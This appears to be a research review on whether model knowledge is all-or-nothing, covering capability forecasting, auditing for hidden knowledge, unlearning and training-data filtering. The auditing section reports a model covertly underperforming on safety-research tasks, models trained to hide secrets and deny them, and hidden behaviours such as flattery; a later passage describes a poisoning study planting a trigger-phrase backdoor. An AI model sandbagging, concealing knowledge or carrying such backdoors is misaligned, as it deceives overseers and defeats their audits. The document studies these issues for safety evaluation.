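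When the data strongly favoured the right rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent on sentences that distinguished the rules, while some scored 0. Three-layer networks gave mixed results, mostly scoring around 70 per cent in a single cluster, so only the larger networks were all-or-nothing here. The six-layer networks that scored 0 had learned a definite rule, but the wrong one. A test that counted only correct answers would not distinguish them from networks that had learned no rule.

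None of these experiments shows that a successful run contains discrete concepts. Runs could form two clusters even if each run changes gradually and its knowledge is graded, because a small early advantage might grow throughout training.

### Ordinary training and broad benchmarks

Runs of ordinary language models look more alike. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 complete training runs of Pythia models, ten at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues also studied. On tests where the models scored above chance, accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, and both had sudden rises in training loss.

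This is evidence against large differences between runs on general tests, but it is little evidence about abilities that are about to emerge. On four harder tests, all the models were at chance, so none was near a threshold that some runs could cross before others. On two science tests, the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 for most of training on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar total scores can therefore differ in which questions they get right. This could happen if the runs learned different discrete concepts, but also if learning was gradual and the models often had only a slight preference between answers.

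A much larger comparison found that none of its 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition described in the standard definition. Berti and colleagues report that Kun Sun and Rong Wang analysed 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. The curves were continuous but uneven, and gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

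These results make it less likely that broad benchmarks usually jump at a particular size. They are weaker evidence about single abilities, because each benchmark combines many of them. The analysis also pooled models with different designs and training data, so the pooled curve could be smooth even if each model family had a sharp threshold at a different size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

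This evidence supports at most a limited role for discrete learning. It probably explains some jumps on narrow tasks where every question needs the same procedure or format. It is not needed to explain steep gains on tasks with many parts, and there is little evidence that any of the well-known jumps in large language models happened because smaller models lacked the representation vector for a concept.

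### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

A strict score may be the right one for a safety tester. Suppose making a dangerous substance takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole procedure right 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, this rises to 60 per cent. The increase in danger would be real even if the model's knowledge had grown gradually. The change in accuracy on each step would be easier to forecast, so testers should measure the steps as well as the whole procedure. A person using the model might also correct some of its errors, so a model could be dangerous with a much lower score.

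Larger samples help too. A model that gets each of the ten steps right half the time completes the procedure about once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 attempts would probably produce no successes. Berti and colleagues describe PASSUNTIL, a method that samples answers repeatedly to estimate very low success rates. Its developers used it to forecast performance, though only for models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

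If the ability depends on a piece that small models lack completely, more samples will not reveal it. Researchers can instead train a small model directly on the task. Snell and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found that this *fine-tuning* made abilities appear at smaller sizes, and that the size of the shift helped predict when larger models would gain them without fine-tuning. The forecasts extended only to about four times the scale of the models tested. For dangerous tasks, developers would also have to create a small model with some of the capability they are worried about.

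Forecasting from the overall training loss also has limits. One method predicts a larger model's loss and then uses it to predict the model's test score. Berti and colleagues report errors of about 5 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10 per cent for one with 13 billion. But they also describe two versions of Llama 2 7B that researchers had adapted to new languages. The versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, yet their test scores differed by up to seven percentage points. The weaker version had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and this could not be seen from its loss.

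Differences between runs are another source of error. If a small model has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring an ability, a single run will probably miss it, and developers would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for very small models, and partial resets like those of Zhao and colleagues might make it feasible for somewhat larger ones, but not for the largest. Average scores can also mislead. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks became wider because the chance of success changed, even though the accuracy of the successful runs increased throughout.

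A single result from a large model is weak evidence about its successor. If one training run lacks a dangerous ability partly by chance, another run of the same size might acquire it without any change in design. Developers would therefore have to test each new model, even if it is no larger than the last one. Even a small chance that a run is highly capable of something dangerous could matter more than the average score across runs.

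## Finding knowledge that a model holds but does not show

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. Models can even underperform without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed less of the work on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. Auditors therefore look for knowledge in other ways, such as reading a model's activations or asking for the same fact in unusual ways. All-or-nothing representation would make their work easier, but only if it applies to what they measure. The theory concerns the representation vector of a single concept, while most of the evidence from audits concerns single stored facts.

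### A cut between present and absent

Suppose an auditor can measure how strongly a model represents each of many concepts, on a scale where 0 means no vector and 1 means a full-length one. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If every true strength is either 0 or 1, the auditor can set a threshold at 0.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations from both. About 0.6 per cent of absent concepts will score above the threshold, and about the same share of present ones will score below it. If the errors are independent, averaging four measurements of each concept halves the standard deviation and reduces both error rates to about three in ten million.

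If the true strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any cutoff is arbitrary. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the label of a tenth of all concepts, even with perfect measurement. With the original noise, about 16 per cent of concepts are measured on the wrong side of a 0.5 cutoff, and averaging four measurements only halves that share. The auditor would also have to find out how strong a representation must be before the model can use it.

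Even with two clean clusters, a low error rate can mislead when the model lacks most of the concepts on the auditor's list. If a model has 100 of 10,000 concepts, a single round of measurements flags about 99 of those 100, along with about 61 that the model lacks. Nearly four in ten flags are wrong, so the auditor should measure the flagged concepts again.

This advantage is inferred from the theory and has not been shown in language models. Guo and colleagues found two clusters of feature lengths in toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. When some features were more common than others, the lengths within the upper cluster also varied with frequency. If a rare concept had a true strength of 0.7, a cut at 0.5 would miss it 16 per cent of the time. The main published tests of auditing methods count how often an auditor uncovers a secret or how many facts a model reveals. They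 don't examine whether the strengths of internal signals form two clusters, so they don't settle whether the advantage exists in language models.

### Stored facts that models cannot recall

Researchers can use a model's answers alone to partly distinguish facts it lacks from facts it holds but cannot access. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

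To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as *encoded* if the model got more than half of its answers right on at least one of these tasks.

To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction (where Oasis first played) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk). They collected eight answers to every question and counted the fact as known only if more than half of the answers to each of these four were right. They ran the recall tests both with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The results gave five profiles.

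| Profile | Is the fact encoded? | Can the model recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent. Smaller models more often had not encoded the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while recall failures rose to as much as 33 per cent.

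Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones. Dangerous technical details are probably obscure too, so an auditor who relies on direct questions may miss a larger share of them than of common knowledge.

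In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Since each fact needs only one step, Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored rather than deduce the answer.

However, their definitions can make graded knowledge look like a recall failure. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right each time it answers any question about a fact, with or without the passage. With eight answers per question, it has a 59 per cent chance of passing any one question. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 84 per cent of the time, but all four recall questions only 12 per cent of the time. The fact would usually count as encoded but not known, although the model was equally good at every question.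 Calderon and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs, but whatever the cut-off, a fact needs only one pass to count as encoded and four to count as known.

The results on reverse questions are better evidence of a problem with access to stored facts. GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. With four answers to choose from, no model did clearly worse on the reverse questions, and nine did better. If the models had stored only a weak link in the reverse direction, the answer should have been harder to recognise as well as to produce.

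The high rate of encoding may not apply to other material. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia, but specialised papers may appear less often in the training data or not at all. An auditor also needs the original passage to run the encoding test.

### Right answers that models do not produce

A model can also rank an answer highly internally without ever giving it. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. For each answer, they then compared external scores, which used only the model's token probabilities, with an internal score from a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

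Measured by the fraction of answer pairs ranked correctly, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama 3 to 57 per cent for Gemma 2. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these rankings could be luck, especially where the model had produced few distinct wrong answers.

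One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". The table shows how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

| How the method scores an answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
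| Probability that the model produces it | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability that the model calls it true | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 |

Using a threshold of one half, an auditor would conclude that the model lacked this fact if they measured what it produces, but that the same model, with the same weights, had the fact if they read its activations or asked it to check the answer.

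Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems available only through a model's internals. This is plausible, and it would mean that whether knowledge counts as hidden depends partly on how hard the auditor tries. The probe is also less useful for an open-ended search, because it picked out "Volvo Buses" only after the researchers had supplied that answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown recipe has no list of candidate answers to supply.

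### How partial access blurs the two groups

Even if a model stores every fact either completely or not at all, an auditor can see a continuous spread of scores that hides the divide between stored and missing facts. This happens when a question reaches a stored fact with a probability that varies from fact to fact. Stored facts then score anywhere from zero to one, while missing facts all score close to zero.

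In this situation, a high score is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but a low score is only weak evidence that it hasn't. The facts that score near zero include both missing facts and stored facts that the question did not elicit. Measuring the score more precisely does not separate them, because both kinds really do score near zero.

Asking in different ways can reveal more of what a model knows. If each of three methods reaches 60 per cent of the stored facts, and their failures are independent, together they will miss only 6.4 per cent. But the failures are unlikely to be independent. Obscure facts are generally harder to recall, so the methods will probably miss many of the same ones, and the combined miss rate will be higher than 6.4 per cent.

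### Audits with known secrets

To test auditing methods properly, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three groups of models that act on a secret but deny having it. The first group gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold". The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish. The third gives advice that fits the user's gender while denying that it knows it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

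The researchers compared methods that use only text with methods that read activations. The most successful text methods made the model continue an answer that the auditor had begun, or write the user's next message instead of its own. The methods that read activations included sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and lists the tokens they would predict. The table shows the results when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

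| Secret | Best text methods | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| An encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than the answer alone |
| The user's gender | Over 90% success | Better than the answer alone |

Adding random noise to the activations, or making the model's choice of words more random, helped little with any of the secrets.

The internal methods did better when the model needed its secret to answer an ordinary request than when it was asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of the secret. This is a problem for any test that measures the strength of a concept, because a model may have a full-length vector for the concept and still show no signal if the prompt does not activate it. An auditor therefore has to choose tasks that require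 the knowledge.

Cywiński and colleagues also applied the internal methods to the original models, which had not yet learned the secrets. The methods' outputs gave the auditor little or no help there, so its successes with the trained models came mostly from the secrets and not from lucky guesses. In an earlier draft of the paper, the internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word because training on a narrow set of examples had biased the activations towards it. Artificial secrets can therefore be easier to find than knowledge that a model picks up in ordinary training. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options.

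*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Because these are tendencies rather than facts, the results apply only indirectly to hidden knowledge. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation completed as plain text.

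The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator rarely used the tool, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. An audit can therefore fail despite a clear internal signal if nobody recognises what the signal means.

Another approach is to train a model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour and observe how it learns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a proof of concept. This requires examples of the behaviour in advance, and the paper does not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour the model has. Without these error rates, an auditor cannot tell how much weight to give a negative result.

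### Knowledge that developers trained models to withhold

Some publicly available models withhold knowledge even though no researcher planted a secret in them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese open models that often refuse to discuss topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or give false answers about them. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must have stored at least some of the facts.

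The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 true facts that good answers could mention. Across ten answers to each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned 26 per cent of the facts. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honest behaviour, it mentioned 73 per cent. The examples contained nothing about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model's weights.

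The remaining 27 per cent of the facts could be hidden in the Qwen model or absent from it. The list of facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen may never have learned some of them. No method removed all false answers, so the researchers could not assume they had reached everything the model had stored.

A method that works on one kind of secret may fail on another. Having the model write the user's next message exposed two of the three planted secrets in more than 90 per cent of cases, but on the censored models it produced less honest answers than ordinary questions did. The sparse autoencoder that Casademunt and colleagues tried gave no good evidence of hidden facts either, because most of its features tracked the words in the text.

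Detecting that an answer was false was easier than finding the true one. When a censored model was shown its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged whether the answer was true almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Probes trained on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest instructions also detected false answers fairly well. An auditor could use such tests to learn which topics a model answers falsely, even without knowing what it is withholding.

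### Concepts missing from feature dictionaries

An auditor who lists a model's features with a sparse autoencoder and finds none for a dangerous concept has only weak evidence that the model lacks that concept. In Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could name every London borough and many individual streets. Yet the largest sparse autoencoder, with room for 34 million features, had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

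If a dictionary has the same success rate with dangerous concepts, a failed search for one should change an auditor's mind only a little. If an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the concept, and the dictionary would list it 60 per cent of the time when the model has it and never when it doesn't, a failed search lowers the chance to 29 per cent. With two clean clusters and a cut at 0.5, as in the earlier example, a single negative measurement would lower the chance to about 0.6 per cent.

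Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Only about 12 million of the dictionary's 34 million features were ever active, and a concept that appeared about once in 12 million tokens had roughly an even chance of getting its own feature. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have the same chance of including a chemical mentioned once in a billion tokens. Training it would require far more data, because each concept must appear enough times for the dictionary to learn it.

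A concept can also be present without a feature of its own. For example, the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If the dictionary represents a concept this way, a search for its name will miss it. The model itself might also combine more general features instead of keeping a separate vector for the concept, and then even a perfect dictionary would have no entry for it.

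More recent work suggests that larger dictionaries add detail without losing the broad features. Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as their smaller ones but many more narrow ones, as their recovery principle predicts. In the largest Gemini dictionary, one chain of features narrowed from music to jazz to John Coltrane, and another from food to potatoes to hash browns.

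Larger dictionaries also separated concepts that smaller ones had mixed. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one feature responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers toy and film franchise, while the largest dictionary had a separate feature for the franchise. An auditor using the small dictionary could have missed one of these concepts, because the feature's strongest examples might have shown only the other.

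These results make it more plausible that a large enough dictionary would contain the missing boroughs, but they do not test this. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models rather than chatbots, and their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, was far smaller than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Enlarging a dictionary may also be an inefficient way to find rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider features like the circle of weekdays, which a dictionary can describe roughly with a few directions and more precisely with dozens. If the circle is common in the data, using new directions to describe it slightly better may reduce the error more than using them to add a rare concept.

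They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the error on a feature falls as n^(−β) when the dictionary uses n directions for it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 6.3 times as many features. The loss can be much greater when a single common feature keeps absorbing new directions. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million directions found only 3 million features and used nearly all the remaining directions on a single feature.

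They do not know whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. In some of their tests on artificial data, where the points varied in both direction and distance from the centre, extra directions soon stopped helping. A dictionary would then gain little from using more directions for the same feature, and could use them for rarer concepts. Until researchers can tell which case applies to language models, the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to how many rare concepts it covers.

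## Establishing that dangerous knowledge is absent

A search for dangerous knowledge can find nothing even when the weights contain it. Researchers have therefore tried two more direct approaches. They train a model further to see whether the knowledge comes back, or they keep the knowledge out of the training data from the start. In this section, "all-or-nothing" applies to a single stored fact or concept, whereas a dangerous capability usually depends on many facts and concepts.

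### The relearning test

*Unlearning* methods adjust a trained model's weights so that it stops giving certain answers. To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers can fine-tune the model on the same subject. If the model can give those answers again after very little training, they presume the knowledge was in the weights all along.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already has. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that counting the training steps needed to recover a fact gives no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps learning it from scratch would take. Under their stricter definition of absence, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 if its weights would not be predictably different had the true date been 1949.

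One test of unlearning uses facts that nobody could work out from one another. It involves applying an unlearning method to all of the facts, retraining the model on four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. Retraining could not teach the model the held-out facts, so any it recovers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

One study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using questions on the years of historical events, school and university subjects, and hazardous science. Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden. This remains true after allowing for lucky guesses, which the figure includes. If the original model scored 60 per cent on questions with four options, 88 per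 cent of that score would be about 79 per cent of what it knew beyond guessing.

As a check, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They trained invented birthdays into the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 per cent.

A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test is also small, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, so a model that scored no better than guessing could still have about 7 per cent of the held-out facts. If facts are all-or-nothing, that is about 11 complete facts out of 157.

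Test results also depend on which facts are used. When the researchers had added invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35 per cent, which is close to guessing. The researchers suspect that facts added this way are easier to erase than facts from the original training, so tests on planted facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

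### Suppressed or removed

Later work mostly supports the view that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than deleting it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore much of the supposedly deleted information. The methods had changed the final decision but left the relevant features in the middle layers. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that most approximate methods produce models that work differently internally from models retrained without the data. Forgotten material can also return by accident. In *CATA* (2026), classifiers that had unlearned several classes in sequence partly regained the earlier ones while unlearning later ones.

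Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) provide something close to the missing baseline in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, some with the biology articles and some without, then measured how much further training each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything. Models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology text. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it needed only 13 million, so it had evidently kept a great deal of its biology knowledge.

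### Leaving the material out of training

*Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", reserves the word for methods whose result matches retraining without the data to be removed. The surest way to meet that standard is to leave the data out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out data on hazardous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each.

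Their strong filter removed the 8 or 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a classifier to keep the flagged documents that were harmless. They measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, which tests biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing would score 25 per cent on both versions of the test. They measured general ability by the average score on four other tests.

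| Model | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering had little effect on general ability. When the model could not compare the answer options, filtering reduced its score on hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing. When the options were visible, the filtered models still beat guessing by at least half the unfiltered model's margin. Test-taking tricks may explain some of this. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, and although the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, some clues probably remained. The rest may be knowledge from material the filter missed or from the biology it allowed. The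 unfiltered model was also weak, so these results can't show how well filtering would work on a model that knew the subject thoroughly.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. The same text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous subjects. Text on unrelated subjects could not have taught this knowledge, so the model with circuit breaking must have already stored it.

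Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

A filter can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering became more effective as models grew, at least up to the largest size tested.

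### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the most medical of the removed documents harder for the model to predict. They then measured how many million tokens of medical papers each finished model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

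| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed more than 20 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as with document filtering alone, and it predicted general text almost as well. But every model relearned the subject, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training data. Each result also comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

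The model with suppression relearned more slowly than the model with filtering alone, but this does not mean that it had less medical knowledge. It had trained on medical documents, though in reverse, while the model with filtering alone had never seen them. On Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights of the model with suppression may well contain more information about those documents.

Token counts are informative only when compared within the same experiment, because the experiments used different subjects, models, fine-tuning texts and measures of success. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model relearned the missing material after 0.1 million tokens. The filtered models in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues took 85 to 92 million, and those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning for up to about 300 million.

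### Why relearning speed is not a clean measure

How fast a model learns depends on both what its weights already contain and how they respond to training. A model that knows Spanish and Italian would probably learn Portuguese quickly, even if it had never seen a word of it. Similarly, a model trained only on permitted biology could learn a forbidden part of the subject quickly.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proving that a model can contain no information from the excluded data and still recover the capability in a single training step. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every prompt but change at different speeds during further training. A guarantee based only on the information in a model would have to hold for whichever of these equivalent sets learns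 fastest.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Rewriting a model in a form that gives the same answers was enough to make the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse. These tests were much shorter than the original ones, at 293 training steps, and used only three runs for each comparison, so they do not show that filtering never slows relearning. Rosati and colleagues say that their result limits what developers can certify but does not settle whether filtering is useful.

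Knowledge can also be present but almost undetectable. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, a model has a single weight that starts at zero. One harmful example moves it up if the answer is "yes" and down if the answer is "no", and every later harmless example shrinks it by a fixed proportion. If the harmful example moves the weight by 0.1 and each of 50 harmless ones shrinks it by a tenth, it ends up about 0.0005 from zero, but its sign still gives the answer. Noise in a real model could hide so small a trace, but the example is a reason not to assume that a fact is missing because its signal is very weak.

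This objection applies less to Deeb and Roger's test, which depends on which facts return rather than how fast. A held-out date that returns must have come from the weights, however long the retraining took. If the date does not return, the model may have lost it or may still store it in a form that responds slowly to training.

### Small leaks and storage thresholds

Every filter misses some documents. The data-mixing experiments of Gu and colleagues suggest that a few missed documents might do no harm, because a model stores a fact only if the fact is common enough in its training data. Suppose a fact is 20 times as common as a model's threshold, and a filter removes 99 per cent of its mentions. The fact's frequency falls to a fifth of the threshold, so the model should not store it.

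A larger model might store what the filter misses. By the relation that Gu and colleagues measured, the threshold is about 14 times lower for a model ten times larger, so the same leak would be nearly three times the threshold. The leak would reach the threshold in a model only four times larger. To protect the tenfold larger model equally well, the filter could miss only about 0.07 per cent of mentions instead of 1 per cent.

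Larger models also usually train on more text, so the number of missed documents may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach the behaviour, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest models'. With 100 documents, the behaviour did not appear.

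This fits fairly well with a threshold based on share, despite the apparent conflict. Gu and colleagues measured a threshold share that falls slightly faster than model size rises. If training text grows in proportion to model size, as it did in half of these runs, the number of mentions needed to store a fact should stay nearly constant, falling by a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because one experiment concerns facts that compete for a model's limited capacity, and the other concerns a behaviour that uses very little of it.

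If the number of examples a model needs to learn a subject stays nearly constant as training collections grow, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents becomes less effective. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 documents on a dangerous subject and the filter misses 1 per cent, so 100 get through. In a collection 20 times larger with the same mix, 2,000 get through, which may be more than enough for the larger model to learn the subject.

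Still, 250 documents is not a general limit for dangerous knowledge, because the planted documents all taught the same simple response, while a technical procedure involves many separate facts, each of which needs its own mentions. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different planted behaviour.

Direct tests of imperfect filters have found no clearly safe error rate. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish when it was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and the filter's effect dropped quickly when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors made their medical filter much less effective. They also warn that large enough models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that slip through, which would reverse the trend of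 filtering working better on larger models.

These tests don't rule out a threshold for each fact. Spanish stories all teach the same language, so every missed story adds to the same skill. Medicine contains many separate facts, but the researchers measured only the average error across medical text, and an average can hide sharp thresholds for individual facts.

Shilov and colleagues also tried to contain leaks by reserving a few neurons and one attention head per layer for Spanish. They let text labelled as Spanish change only those parts, then set them to zero after training. Most of the effect of unlabelled Spanish text also went into the reserved parts. In one run, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would normally have learned from about 1 million. The largest model in this experiment had 64 million parameters, so the method remains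 a proof of concept.

### A missing concept and a missing capability

Even a perfect filter would guarantee only that certain documents had no influence on the model. A model retrained without them could still work out their contents from other material. It would then still have the capability, even though it met the definition of unlearning in *Position*.

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on collections with no flagged images still produced unsafe ones. A stricter filter reduced the rate only from 16.6 to 13.6 per cent. Both filters may have missed some unsafe training images, and the generators may also have combined things they had learned from safe ones. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from fragments quoted occasionally in its English training documents. A filter that judged whole documents would probably have passed most of those documents.

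It is unclear how far this extends to dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. The answer probably depends largely on what knowledge is missing from the data. A model may be able to deduce a general principle from related chemistry, but not an arbitrary detail such as a catalogue number.

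A model can also represent a broad concept without having detailed knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford trained probes to detect medical text from the activations of their filtered models, and the probes worked almost as well as those trained on unfiltered models. Probes were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models may mainly be separating familiar from unfamiliar text. A feature for "medicine" is therefore poor evidence that a model knows enough to treat a patient.

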